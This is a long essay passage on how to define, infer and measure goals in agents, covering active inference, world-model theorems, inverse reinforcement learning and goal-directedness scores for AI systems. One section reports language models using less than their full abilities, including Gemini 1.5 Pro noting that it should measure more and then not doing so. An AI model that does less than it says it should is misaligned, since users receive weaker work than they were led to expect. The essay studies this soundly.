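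This agent is a problem for the claim that inference only relocates the goal. It planned, and it acted as if it wanted to hit the ball, but nothing in it represented a hit as something to seek. Its tacit goal came from a general aversion to ambiguity and the experimenters' decision to make misses unpredictable. If they had sent random input after hits instead, the same agent would presumably have learned to miss. The formula for scoring plans still favoured certain outcomes, but an engineer could not have changed its target as easily as they could change a prior preference.

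The researchers then gave the agent an intended state, hitting the ball, and after three simulated minutes it played the harder game fluently. An inductive agent works backwards from the intended state. It lists the states one move away, then those two moves away, and so on until the list includes its present state. If the target is 12 moves away, the agent rules out any move to a state from which it could not reach the target in 11.

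The benefit was clearest in a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with four balls, three towers and 360 possible arrangements. Two agents each attempted 100 problems, and both compared only their next moves. One also had the final arrangement as an intended state, and it solved every problem. The other had only a preference for observations that resembled the final arrangement, and it failed whenever the solution needed five or more moves.

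An agent can have both an intended state and prior preferences, and an engineer can change one without changing the other. In a maze, one agent intended to reach a certain square and preferred white squares to black ones. It took a shortcut across a black square when this preference was mild, but when the preference was stronger it reached the same destination by a route of about 20 steps that avoided all black squares.

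Friston and colleagues also claim that reinforcement learning can't explain planning or intentional behaviour. This is somewhat plausible for the cells in the dish, since nobody knows what would reward them. But it is too strong for the Tower of Hanoi, where a model-based planner with a reward at the final arrangement could work backwards in much the same way and could easily handle 360 arrangements. The puzzle shows the advantage of representing a distant goal, whether we call it an intended state or a reward.

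### A goal in a model of the frontal cortex

*Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* applies these ideas to recordings from monkeys. In one experiment, monkeys moved a cursor through a maze in three steps. While they prepared to move, different neurons were active at the same time for different steps of the plan. The paper's model has 25 locations and five possible actions at each of the three steps. Its goal is a prior preference for one location, stored separately from its information about where actions lead. When the goal was one square up and two to the left, the simulated neurons for "up first", "left second" and "left third" competed with other neurons and then stayed active together.

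The habit term also explained a result from another experiment, in which monkeys saw two targets and only afterwards learned whether to look at them in the same or the reverse order. Before the cue, their brain activity favoured the same order. The model reproduced this when the researchers gave forward (same-order) plans a higher starting probability, and it changed its plan when a "backward" cue arrived.

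The match with the recordings supports the idea that the frontal cortex holds a whole plan at once. It is weaker evidence that the cortex stores a goal separately, because the researchers put the prior preference into the model by hand and mainly compared activity that represents actions and targets. The paper also cites recurrent networks that learned to hold plans in a similar way. Testing for a separately stored goal would require finding the neurons that encode the preferred location, changing their activity, and checking whether the animal replans without misjudging where its actions lead.

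### The dark room

The dark-room problem is the objection that agents that try to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing surprising would ever happen to them. The usual reply is that animals expect to be fed, so hunger would surprise them, and they go out to look for food.

Expected free energy can also give an agent a reason to leave a dark room when it likes all sights equally. Take an agent with four possible sights, darkness and three pictures. In the dark room it sees only darkness, so the risk is ln 4, or 1.39. In a gallery it is equally likely to see any of the four, and what it sees depends reliably on where it stands. Both the risk and the ambiguity are then zero, so it prefers the gallery. A screen that flashes the four sights at random also has no risk, but its ambiguity is 1.39, which makes it as bad as the dark room. As Parr notes, an agent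 that likes everything equally should look for observations it is uncertain about.

But if the agent has a 97% preference for darkness and 1% for each picture, the dark room scores 0.03 and the gallery 2.08, so it will stay in the dark, as a mole might. We therefore can't predict where a surprise-avoiding agent will go without knowing what it prefers. This answers the critic, but only by giving the prior preference the role that a goal has in other theories.

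### Beliefs and desires

Another objection is that active inference blurs the difference between believing that something will happen and wanting it to happen. Millidge and colleagues say that active inference uses a model biased towards predicting that the agent's preferences will be satisfied, while methods like Levine's keep an accurate model and add the goal from outside. They think this bias makes active inference somewhat less flexible but also leads to more purposeful exploration.

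A defender can point out that expected free energy contains two distributions, one for what the agent predicts and one for what it prefers. Calling both expectations is confusing, but the agent can keep them separate, and they must respond differently to evidence. Suppose the pole robot treated its 90% preference as an ordinary belief based on ten journeys, nine of them successful. After 90 failures in a row, it would expect to arrive 9% of the time, so it would mostly seek to fail. If a robot is to keep trying, the evidence that changes its predictions must not change its preference. Designers usually ensure this by fixing the preference by hand.

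An observer has a harder time separating an agent's beliefs from its values. Rosas and colleagues describe a way to change an agent's probabilities and rewards together so that its preferences among plans stay the same. In the earlier choice between a safe reward of 1 and a 30% chance of 2, one agent believes the true odds, so it values the gamble at 0.6 and plays safe. Another thinks it has a 56% chance of winning, but values the prize at 0.67 and the safe option at 0.5. It values the gamble at 0.375, so it also plays safe. The two agents would also agree about every other gamble, as long as we adjusted the second agent's beliefs and values by the same rule.

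However, that rule makes the second agent's beliefs depend on the prize. If the prize rises from 2 to 3, the agent's supposed chance of winning has to rise from 56% to 63%, although the gamble's odds have not changed. If we find a state inside the agent that varies with how often it wins but not with the size of the prize, we have good reason to call that state the belief.

Brain damage offers some evidence of this separation between goals and beliefs in people. Parr describes patients with damage to the middle of the prefrontal cortex who can still tell which choice suits the situation but lack the motivation to make it. Damage to the sides of the prefrontal cortex should instead impair the ability to infer the situation and keep it in mind. The first group seem to have lost a goal while keeping the relevant beliefs, but Parr suggests they may have lost the ability to predict how an outcome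 would feel in the body, which would be a missing belief.

### Does any behaviour fit some prior?

Critics also say that active inference can explain anything. If an agent sits in the dark, for example, one can always say that it expected darkness. Parr acknowledges that the link between expected outcomes and goals relies on a circular definition of goals as the things we act to attain. The same problem arose with rewards in the compass robot example.

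As with rewards, researchers can fix the preferences in advance, or at least compare models that could fail. Parr cites work by Mirza and colleagues, who fitted models with and without an information-seeking term to people's behaviour in a simple task. The models with the term explained the behaviour better. This tests one part of expected free energy, but it doesn't show that the participants' brains store a separate prior preference. Torresan and colleagues note that researchers have paid hardly any attention to how to specify the preference distribution, so the charge still has some force in practice.

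### Goal-models

Richard Ngo, who co-wrote the definition of planning towards internally represented goals, has since suggested what such a goal might look like. In *On Goal-Models* (2026), Ngo proposes that intelligent agents have goal-models, which are the same kind of thing as world models but represent how the agent wants the world to be. The idea draws on predictive processing, the family of theories that includes active inference. If beliefs and goals have the same form, we can ask how far apart they are and whether the agent is moving from one towards the other.

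Ngo contrasts goal-models with utility functions. A utility function scores every possible world, usually based on a few simple features, while a goal-model is rich in detail but useful mainly near the goal. An architect may have a detailed idea of how the parts of a cathedral should fit together, yet be unable to score every other cathedral or say which gambles between them would be acceptable. Similarly, a rocket locked onto a target corrects its course without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction.

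This kind of steering works less well when the goal is far off. A school student who wants to run a large company, for example, has to choose between plans. Ngo suggests that people make such choices by trying to maintain an identity, such as being a successful person. A reader asked where identities come from and why people prefer some to others. One reply was that new identities fit earlier ones, and that the earliest depend on what the brain's chemistry rewarded. On this view, reward is still at least part of the explanation of how goals arise.

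Another reader was sceptical of the details of the active-inference framing but liked the proposal's emphasis on local steering. A different reader offered decision transformers, a kind of return-conditioned policy, as a toy example of an agent that works from a goal without a utility function, but noted that they do not reliably choose the action most likely to bring about the result they are conditioned on. Representing a goal in the input is therefore not enough to make a system good at reaching it.

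Ngo calls the idea inchoate, and how much goal-models differ from utility functions depends on their form. If a goal-model is a probability distribution over outcomes, as a prior preference is, then its logarithm gives every outcome a score, much as a utility function does, and the difference largely disappears. To remain distinct, a goal-model would need some other form, perhaps a partial design like the architect's, which guides the next correction without ranking all the alternatives. Such a design could still pass the four-part test, because someone could change the plan of the cathedral without changing what the architect believes about stone.

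## What behaviour reveals about an agent's internal structure

Often an observer can't edit an agent's preferences or plan and can only study its behaviour. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) relates three things that such an observer might want to know: the agent's policy, its goal, and how the world responds to its actions. Given any two, we can try to work out the third.

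| What we know | What we work out | Name |
|---|---|---|
| World model and goal | Policy | Planning |
| Policy and world model | Goal | Inverse reinforcement learning |
| Policy and goal | World model | The subject of Richens and colleagues' theorem |

Planning is the most familiar of these inferences. If we know what the ice is like and that the robot is heading for the Pole, we can calculate the route a sensible robot will take, except when several routes are equally good. The other two inferences work backwards from behaviour, and inferring a goal is much harder than inferring a world model.

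### Reading a world model from choices

Richens and colleagues consider an agent that accepts goals as instructions. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a hut, then a bridge, then the Pole. The number of subgoals is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also offer alternatives, so that achieving either one is enough.

The theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of each action's outcomes don't change over time. The agent sees the whole state and never chooses at random. It must also be competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If δ = 0.2 and the best agent would achieve a goal 50% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time. The theorem applies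 regardless of how the agent was built or trained.

Under these conditions, an observer can estimate from the policy alone how likely each action is to lead to each state. The method is to offer the agent a choice that works like a bet. Suppose wind stops the pole robot on half of its attempts to go north from a certain camp, and an observer wants to find out how often this happens. The observer gives the robot a goal with two options:

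- start with a step north, and then succeed at most k times in 50 attempts to go north from the camp; or
- start with a step south, and then succeed more than k times in 50 attempts.

The robot returns to the camp after each attempt. It can't influence the wind, so it can only bet on one of the options, and its first step shows which one it chose. The observer repeats the question for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At k = 24, the robot has a 56% chance of succeeding more than 24 times, so a perfect robot starts south. At k = 25, it has a 56% chance of succeeding at most 25 times, so it starts north. From the switch at 25 out of 50, the observer can infer that about half of the attempts succeed.

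An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but only within limits. If P is the true probability and P̂ the observer's estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Fifty attempts give a depth of 101, because each attempt involves two subgoals and the first step adds one more. With P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0, the bound is √(0.5/100), or about 0.07, so the estimate must lie between 0.43 and 0.57. This bound is looser than necessary for a perfect agent, whose switching point can't be wrong by more than one attempt in 50, or 0.02. If the agent might succeed only a tenth as often as the best one, the bound rises to 0.22. Goals of depth 1,001 would return it to 0.07.

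The estimates are less useful for rare events. If a crevasse opens on 1% of attempts, the bound is 0.014, which is larger than the probability. Fifty attempts will probably pass without a crevasse, so even a perfect agent would always bet on few crevasses. The observer would then estimate the probability as zero. An agent could answer these questions correctly without any information about the crevasse.

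The result also depends on the goals taking several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can choose perfectly when pursuing immediate outcomes while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. If the robot only has to be in a certain place tomorrow, it needs to know which action gives it the best chance, but not how good that chance is. If going north and going south gave it the same chance, either choice would be perfect, whether that chance was 1% or 99%.

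Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals up to a depth of 100, the average error fell from 0.156 for agents that had learned from 500 steps of experience to 0.032 for agents that had learned from 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But these agents planned with a built-in learned world model, so the experiment shows only that an observer can recover a model from an agent that has one. It does not show how well the method would work on a network trained without a built-in model.

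### Random choices, hidden states and uneven skill

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. The agent may choose at random, as long as δ is below one half. Without that limit, an agent could toss a coin between the two options every time and still succeed at least half as often as the best agent, but its choices would reveal nothing. Allowing randomness weakens the guarantee, raising the bound from 0.07 to 0.11 in the example with 50 attempts.

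The agent also no longer needs to see the whole state, and the proof even covers an agent that can't see anything. Such an agent can wander at random until it reaches the camp and tries to go north, completing the task without ever finding out. This works because the goals concern the real state of the world and the agent has unlimited time. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals concern only what the agent observes, and might fail if slow success counted for less. So for an agent with poor senses, the extension depends on a rather artificial kind of goal.

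Cifuentes also shows that simpler questions are enough, such as a choice between succeeding r times in a row and failing s times in a row.

A different worry is that no realistic agent is equally competent at everything. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that, for any fixed standard, each agent in a broad class of imperfect agents will fall short on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore test one transition at a time, and certify it if the agent's bets are consistent with the true probability. In their tests, this reduced the guaranteed error from about 0.053 to 0.007 at a depth of 100. In a maze with 625 states, an agent almost always took a near-optimal route to a key and a door placed at certified transitions, but often got stuck in loops when the researchers placed a pen and paper at uncertified ones.

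However, certification requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it, so an auditor must already understand the agent's world to use this method. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent performs badly, an observer can construct a false world model in which the same behaviour would count as competent.

### What "contains" means

Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to Brooks's view that intelligent behaviour doesn't need a model of the world. The theorem is a strong answer if "contains a world model" means that someone could recover the model from the policy. They acknowledge that it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

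The theorem also doesn't establish whether the agent has a goal of its own. The observer supplies the goal and checks whether the agent achieves it. A program that pursued any goal it was given, and did nothing between instructions, would satisfy the assumptions.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that two systems could be alike in all their actual and potential behaviour and still differ in whether they were intelligent, because they processed information differently. He imagined a machine that holds conversations of a limited length. Programmers write a sensible reply to every possible opening remark, then to every possible response to that reply, and so on until the conversation's time limit. The machine only has to find its place in this tree and print the reply stored there.

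A similar table for the pole robot could list the best action for every goal up to depth 101 and every possible history. An observer who tested the table with goals about the wind would see its choice switch from south to north at k = 25, and would recover a probability of one half. The table therefore contains a world model in the theorem's sense, but it is a stored policy and does no planning. Any planning took place when someone filled in the entries. No single entry represents the wind either, so an engineer would have to rewrite the choices that depend on it one by one, whereas in a planner the engineer could change them all by editing one estimate.

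### Could such a table exist?

The usual reply is that nobody could build a machine that memorises every answer. A 2015 essay, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, defends the Turing test, in which a computer has to converse as people do, by arguing that no memorising machine could pass it. The same argument applies to goals. By Cifuentes's count, the number of two-option goals of depth 101 in a world with 20 states and 5 actions has over 6,000 digits. A network with a few billion weights can't store a separate answer for each goal, so if it does well on goals that weren't in its training, it must be computing its answers from something more compact.

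This is a good reply for an agent that can handle arbitrary goals, but as Richens and colleagues point out, the theorem's proof uses only a small set of either-or goals. The same world has 2,000 combinations of a state, an action and a next state. With about 50 questions for each, a table of roughly 100,000 first steps, plus a few hundred entries for finding the way between states, would be enough to answer every question correctly, and it would fit easily on a phone. The observer would recover an accurate world model from a system that could do almost nothing except answer these questions.

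The evidence against a lookup table comes from the agent's success with unfamiliar goals, and the recovered model adds little to it. That success doesn't establish planning, though, since the agent might be looking up stored predictions, as the successor agent did at the fork in the maze.

Another reply to Block, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. The robot's table would also have a behavioural weakness, because it would contain no answer to a goal of depth 102. An observer would have to test goals deeper than 101 to discover this, and might not know where the limit was.

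### The good regulator theorem

The idea that competent agents must contain models goes back at least to Conant and Ashby (1970). Their paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates.

Conant and Ashby proved something more modest than their title claims. Suppose a heater should keep a room at 20 degrees while the outside temperature varies. The best heater makes the room's temperature as predictable as possible, and the simplest of the best heaters always uses the same setting for a given outside temperature. Conant and Ashby counted this fixed pairing of conditions and responses as a model. But if one setting worked at every outside temperature, the simplest good heater would never change its setting, and that constant response would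 count as its "model". John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that such a regulator need not reconstruct anything about the system internally. Richens and colleagues make the same criticism, and it seems decisive against the claim in the title.

Later authors have repaired the theorem in different ways. Wentworth adds an information bottleneck, which can force the best minimal regulator to build a model. For example, if a robot can keep only a few numbers from today's observations and doesn't yet know tomorrow's task, it does best to keep a summary of the world's state.

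Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. They accept that these beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer can attribute only one unchanging belief to it, roughly that things are fine and will stay fine, whereas a detective's beliefs change with every clue. This repair covers every good regulator, but it makes the model partly the observer's, much as Dennett made goals partly the observer's.

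Control engineers have a stricter result, the internal model principle. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) explains, a controller that perfectly cancels a certain kind of disturbance must, under suitable conditions, contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. To cancel the effect of a constant extra load, the controller needs a part that can maintain a constant correction after the error has disappeared. Watt's governor has no such part, so it settles at a slightly lower speed under a heavier load.

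### Why goals are harder to recover

Inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a world model to infer a reward function that the agent might be maximising. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data.

A constant reward is the extreme case because it is consistent with any behaviour. If every state gives the same reward in a task of fixed length, all policies earn the same total, so every policy is optimal.

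An observer can rule out a constant reward by assuming that the agent makes mistakes in a particular way, choosing better actions more often but not always. With the earlier reward of −1 for each day on the ice, a robot three miles from the Pole would go north 88% of the time. With a constant reward it would go north 50% of the time, which no longer fits the robot's behaviour.

But other rewards still produce the same behaviour. If we add 5 points for every mile the robot goes north and subtract 5 for every mile it goes south, any route from there to the Pole gains 15 points overall. Going north is then worth 12 instead of −3, and going south 10 instead of −5. The gap is still 2, so the robot still goes north 88% of the time. The new reward seems to describe a robot that enjoys walking north, and the old one a robot that wants its journey to end, but we couldn't tell which reward it had by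 watching it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this often doesn't matter, because if we only want to know the best policy, any reward with the same best policy will do. It matters more if we want to know what the agent wants.

The assumption about mistakes causes a deeper problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) splits a policy into a reward function and a "planner", which here means whatever turns a reward into behaviour, however irrationally. Many pairs produce the same policy. All three of these robots go straight to the Pole:

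| Reward | How the robot chooses |
|---|---|
| −1 for each day on the ice | Takes the action with the highest total |
| +1 for each day on the ice | Takes the action with the lowest total |
| Any | Ignores the reward and follows a fixed rule that leads to the Pole |

The robot in the second row values the ice but always makes the worst choice for getting what it wants. This seems absurd only because we assume that agents are at least roughly rational. As the paper's title suggests, preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough to rule out this one, because reversing both the reward and the choice adds almost nothing to the description. A fixed rule with no reward at all may be simpler still.

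Observing an agent in different circumstances rules out some of the candidates. Richens and colleagues note that observers need to see an agent's best policy in several environments to determine its reward fully, just as they need to see its policies for several goals to determine its world model. For example, an agent rewarded for reaching the Pole would respond differently to a channel of open water than one rewarded for each step north. But the first two robots in the table would behave identically in every environment, so observers can tell them apart only by making an assumption about rationality or by looking inside them.

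The theorem about world models avoids this difficulty because it assumes competence at goals that the observer has chosen. The observer can check that assumption by counting successes. When the goal is unknown, the observer can't count successes and has to assume that the agent is good at achieving some goal before inferring which one. The problem is worse if the agent's beliefs are also unknown, because different combinations of beliefs and values can predict the same choices.

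### Goals that no reward expresses

The problem so far has been that too many rewards fit, but sometimes none of a given kind does. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied Markov rewards, which depend only on the present situation and not on the history that led to it. One way to specify a task is to say which policies are acceptable, and they prove that for some sets of acceptable policies, no Markov reward ranks every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one.

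*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses an example with two states and two actions, in which the agent must choose a different action in each state. It may choose action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, or the reverse. If a reward made both of these policies optimal, both actions would be optimal in each state. Choosing action 1 in both states would then also be optimal, but the task forbids it.

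The same reasoning excludes an ordinary instruction such as "always go in the same direction", as *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out. It also rules out a reward for which the only best policy is to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, because if all three are equally good, playing rock every time is just as good as mixing them. An agent that maximises reward plus entropy would mix the three, but the preference for mixing comes from the entropy term.

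These results don't conflict with the claim that some reward fits any policy. If a single policy fixes one action in each state, we can assign a reward of 0 to that action and −1 to every other. But there may be no such reward when a goal allows several policies but not mixtures of them. For example, a group of robots might be told to circle the Pole in either direction without turning back. An observer who watched one robot go east all day would infer a reward for going east. After seeing others go west, the observer would find no reward based on position and direction that allowed both routes but ruled out going back and forth.

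The limit comes from the form of the reward, and adding information to the state can remove it. If the state includes the direction of the last step, a reward for repeating that step expresses the instruction exactly. But an observer who left out the direction might conclude that the robots had no common goal, even though they were all following the same instruction.

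## Attributing goals to AI systems

An observer who can't tell which reward an agent maximises may still predict its behaviour well by assuming that it wants something. Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways a person playing chess against a computer can predict its next move. From the physical stance, the player would trace electrical currents through the machine, which is possible only in principle. From the design stance, the player would follow the program's instructions and assume that every part works. From the intentional stance, the player would assume that the computer wants to win, knows the position, and will choose the most rational move. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict moves from the program.

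This suggests a standard for attributing goals, by which a system has a goal to the extent that assuming so helps us predict its behaviour. Dennett thought it irrelevant whether the computer really had desires, because calling them something else would not change any predictions. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes his later, stronger claim that a system we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

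Under Dennett's intentional stance, a system can have a goal without representing it, provided that assuming the goal reliably predicts the system's behaviour. On flat ice, we can predict every step of a robot that steers by compass by assuming it wants to reach the Pole, although nothing in the robot represents the Pole. Dennett expected the stance to work wherever natural selection or a good designer had fitted a system to its needs, and either can produce a stored policy.

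Predictions from the intentional stance can fail. If a mouse sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we predict that it will go to the cheese, and we would be wrong if it ran to the cat. But Dennett noticed that when such a prediction fails, we first suppose that the agent lacked some information or wanted something else more. An observer could explain the compass robot's halt at open water by saying that it didn't know the way round. To avoid explaining away failures like this, the observer has to attribute a specific goal to the agent in advance and then measure how well that goal predicts its behaviour.

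### Scoring a mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's standard into a number. They take a possible goal, expressed as a utility function U that scores outcomes, and build a family of models that pursue it with different degrees of competence. They then ask how much better the best of these models predicts the agent's actions than uniform guessing does:

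score = max over β of the average of Σ [ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/n)]

Here n is the number of available actions and π_β is a model that pursues U. For a single choice, the model gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β rises it chooses the best action more reliably. The average is over what the agent actually does, and the sum is over its decisions.

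In the paper's example, a mouse sees whether cheese is to its left or right, which are equally likely, and then moves left or right. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best model gives that move a probability of 0.8, which requires β = ln 2. The model's average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for uniform guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

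| Mouse | Best model's average log probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0 | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| Moves at random | −0.69 | 0 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0 | 0.69 |

The last row follows from the definition, though it may look like a mistake, because β can be negative. A mouse that never gets the cheese is as unlikely to be moving at random as one that always does. MacDermott and colleagues mention that anyone who dislikes this result can make the score negative when the agent does worse than chance.

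The score measures the strength of the evidence that an agent has a particular goal. Ten moves by the 80% mouse typically make the cheese hypothesis about seven times as probable relative to random movement, compared with 1,024 times for the mouse that always gets the cheese. An agent that can't affect an outcome always scores zero for that outcome.

Reaching an easy goal is also weaker evidence that a system is pursuing it than reaching a difficult one. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a windy grid with a cliff, using agents that had learned the best policy. When they widened the goal from one square to four, the score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies would reach the larger goal. When they instead searched for the utility function that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the agents always headed for the nearest goal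 squares and so looked strongly directed towards those squares in particular.

The researchers also prove that if an agent's choices can affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the outcome. An observer can therefore find signs of a long-term goal without waiting years, but can't tell from the score alone whether the agent pursues the intermediate state for its own sake.

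The score depends on what the observer chooses to measure. An agent that never acts at random gets the highest possible score for pursuing its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would be uninformative. The score also depends on the situations the agent encounters. If the pole robot and the compass robot start 30 miles from the Pole and choose between north and south each day for 30 days, both score 30 × 0.69, or about 20.8 nats, for arriving. An observer would need to test them on different ice to tell them apart.

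### Ability and effort

A low score may mean that an agent is incompetent, not that it lacks the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result with its abilities − random result)

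Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give 15 centimetres on average, the model's abilities should allow 18, and it builds 17. It scores 2/3. A less capable model that should manage only 17 would score 1 for the same tower.

The researchers estimated models' abilities by testing the parts of a task separately. In one task, models had to measure blocks with an unreliable ruler, which they could use as often as they liked, and then build the tallest tower. In a separate test, they only had to estimate a block's height. The researchers simulated towers built with the errors from the separate test and compared them with the towers the models built. In other tasks, models had to divide blocks into two equal towers, build the towers despite random disruptions, or do all of this without knowing the blocks' heights.

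Researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. No model clearly used its full abilities on the tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. Text length did not explain the drop in measurements.

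The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, but this order did not match their ranking by performance. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement, yet did no better than other models when building was part of a larger task. Only one model was tested with motivational prompts. Telling it to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter had the opposite effect, but neither prompt changed the overall result.

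These results describe models that are now well behind the frontier, but the method still applies. Its main weakness is that it measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. If developers trained a model to finish quickly, it may take only one measurement because it is pursuing that goal with full effort. Extra effort can also be a habit. Some of the weaker models got stuck in a loop and measured the same block repeatedly, which would look like dedication to anyone who only counted measurements.

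### A classifier for internal activity

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, look for goal-directedness inside a network. They compare two ways to generate a policy, which are to pick one at random, or to pick a reward function at random and then find a policy that is nearly optimal for it. A policy that is four times as likely to come from the second method as from the first has a goal-directedness of 4. They also use a stricter version with sparse rewards, which are zero almost everywhere, because an agent has to look far ahead to earn them.

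Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a large network, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to estimate them. In artificial worlds with ten states, the most useful clue was whether the policy ever stayed in the same state. Policies that did well on some reward tended to keep moving and keep more options open.

For language models, they used a looser analogy. They trained versions of LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, with feedback either on every token or on only one random token per answer. They then trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart from their internal activity. The classifier still gave higher scores to models with sparser feedback when those models were trained on a different set of problems. Models with feedback on ten tokens scored in between.

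This shows that the density of feedback leaves a recognisable trace in the network, but it falls well short of showing that the network has a goal. Predicting one random token doesn't obviously require more foresight than predicting all of them, and the classifier doesn't identify what a model is aiming at. The researchers also didn't change the network's activity to see whether the model would then pursue something else. Arghal and colleagues, who probed a language model as it crossed a grid, observe that there is still no established method for reliably attributing goals.

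### If actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water without trying to. It doesn't meet the definition, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

Their example is a mouse on ice. It slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time, and there is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right. The mouse gets the cheese 70% of the time if it tries to go right and 30% of the time if it tries to go left. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse went the wrong way three quarters of the time, these figures would swap. A mouse that knew this and wanted the cheese would start trying to go left.

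A thermostat fails the test because, if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, it would keep switching the cooler on in a cold room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its designers together form a system that adapts. Kenton and colleagues treat most trained networks the same way. They count the training process as an agent, but usually not the policy by itself, which is fixed once training ends. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them, which is close to what defenders of stored policies say.

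The definition allows the system time to learn about the change. The agent with cached values at the fork in the maze could therefore meet the definition without planning or representing food A, as long as it is still learning and explores. A language model with fixed weights might also meet it if the model changed its actions after reading in its prompt that two buttons had swapped functions. So the definition excludes accidents like the rock, but it doesn't require the system to represent a goal.

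MacDermott and colleagues object that the method depends on how a researcher draws the diagram. The researcher must label some variables as describing how the world works, and the same mouse counts as an agent with those labels but not without them. The method also gives only a yes-or-no answer. Their own score avoids both problems but covers only the situations it was measured in. They suggest combining the two approaches by recalculating the score after changing the effects of the agent's actions.

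### The case against objective measurement

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful, but deny that the measures reveal an objective property of a system. They begin with a maze that contains no cheese. Every route is equally good for getting cheese, so nobody can distinguish a searching mouse from a wandering one. They then add a black hole that pulls in the mouse whichever way it goes, and say that whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how we formalise the example.

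The black hole poses no serious problem for MacDermott and colleagues' score. If every choice leads to the same utility, the best prediction based on the goal is uniform guessing, so the score is zero however we draw the diagram. The score is also zero in the empty maze, but they say explicitly that a lack of evidence doesn't imply a lack of goal-directedness. Putting the same mouse in a maze with cheese solves this, unless the goal is something that doesn't exist anywhere, like the chemical element in the earlier example. In that case, we would have to look inside the agent or ask it.

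Another objection, raised earlier with the mouse that runs towards cheese, is that behaviour does not settle how specifically to describe a goal. We can add a condition to any description of a goal and get one that fits the observed behaviour equally well. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin, and it is unclear whether legal ownership of the cheese would satisfy the mouse. The same difficulty arose in the grid with the cliff, where the best-fitting utility function was narrower than the reward the agents had learned from.

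The best reply here is to test the distinctions that matter. If the mouse chooses cheddar and brie equally often, it scores zero for the goal of getting cheddar in particular. If researchers blocked the nearest goal squares on the grid, they could see whether the agents went to the others. Such tests never narrow the possible goals to one, just as no amount of behaviour fully determines a reward. But people's goals are vague in the same way. For example, most people have never decided whether legally owning a cheese would satisfy a craving for it.

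In Rajcic and Søgaard's next example, two mice compete for the same cheese. A mouse that runs away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell or may be bluffing, and its best move depends on what it thinks the other mouse thinks. Existing methods can handle such situations, but the calculation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard think this may show that the whole approach of treating goals as internal causes of behaviour is inadequate.

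It could also mean only that the calculation is hard. They concede that failing to measure something doesn't show it is absent. In practice, an observer can often record how one mouse behaves, treat that behaviour as part of the other mouse's surroundings, and calculate the score as before. This would miss some of the reasoning behind a bluff, but a mouse that regularly got the cheese by bluffing would still score well for getting it.

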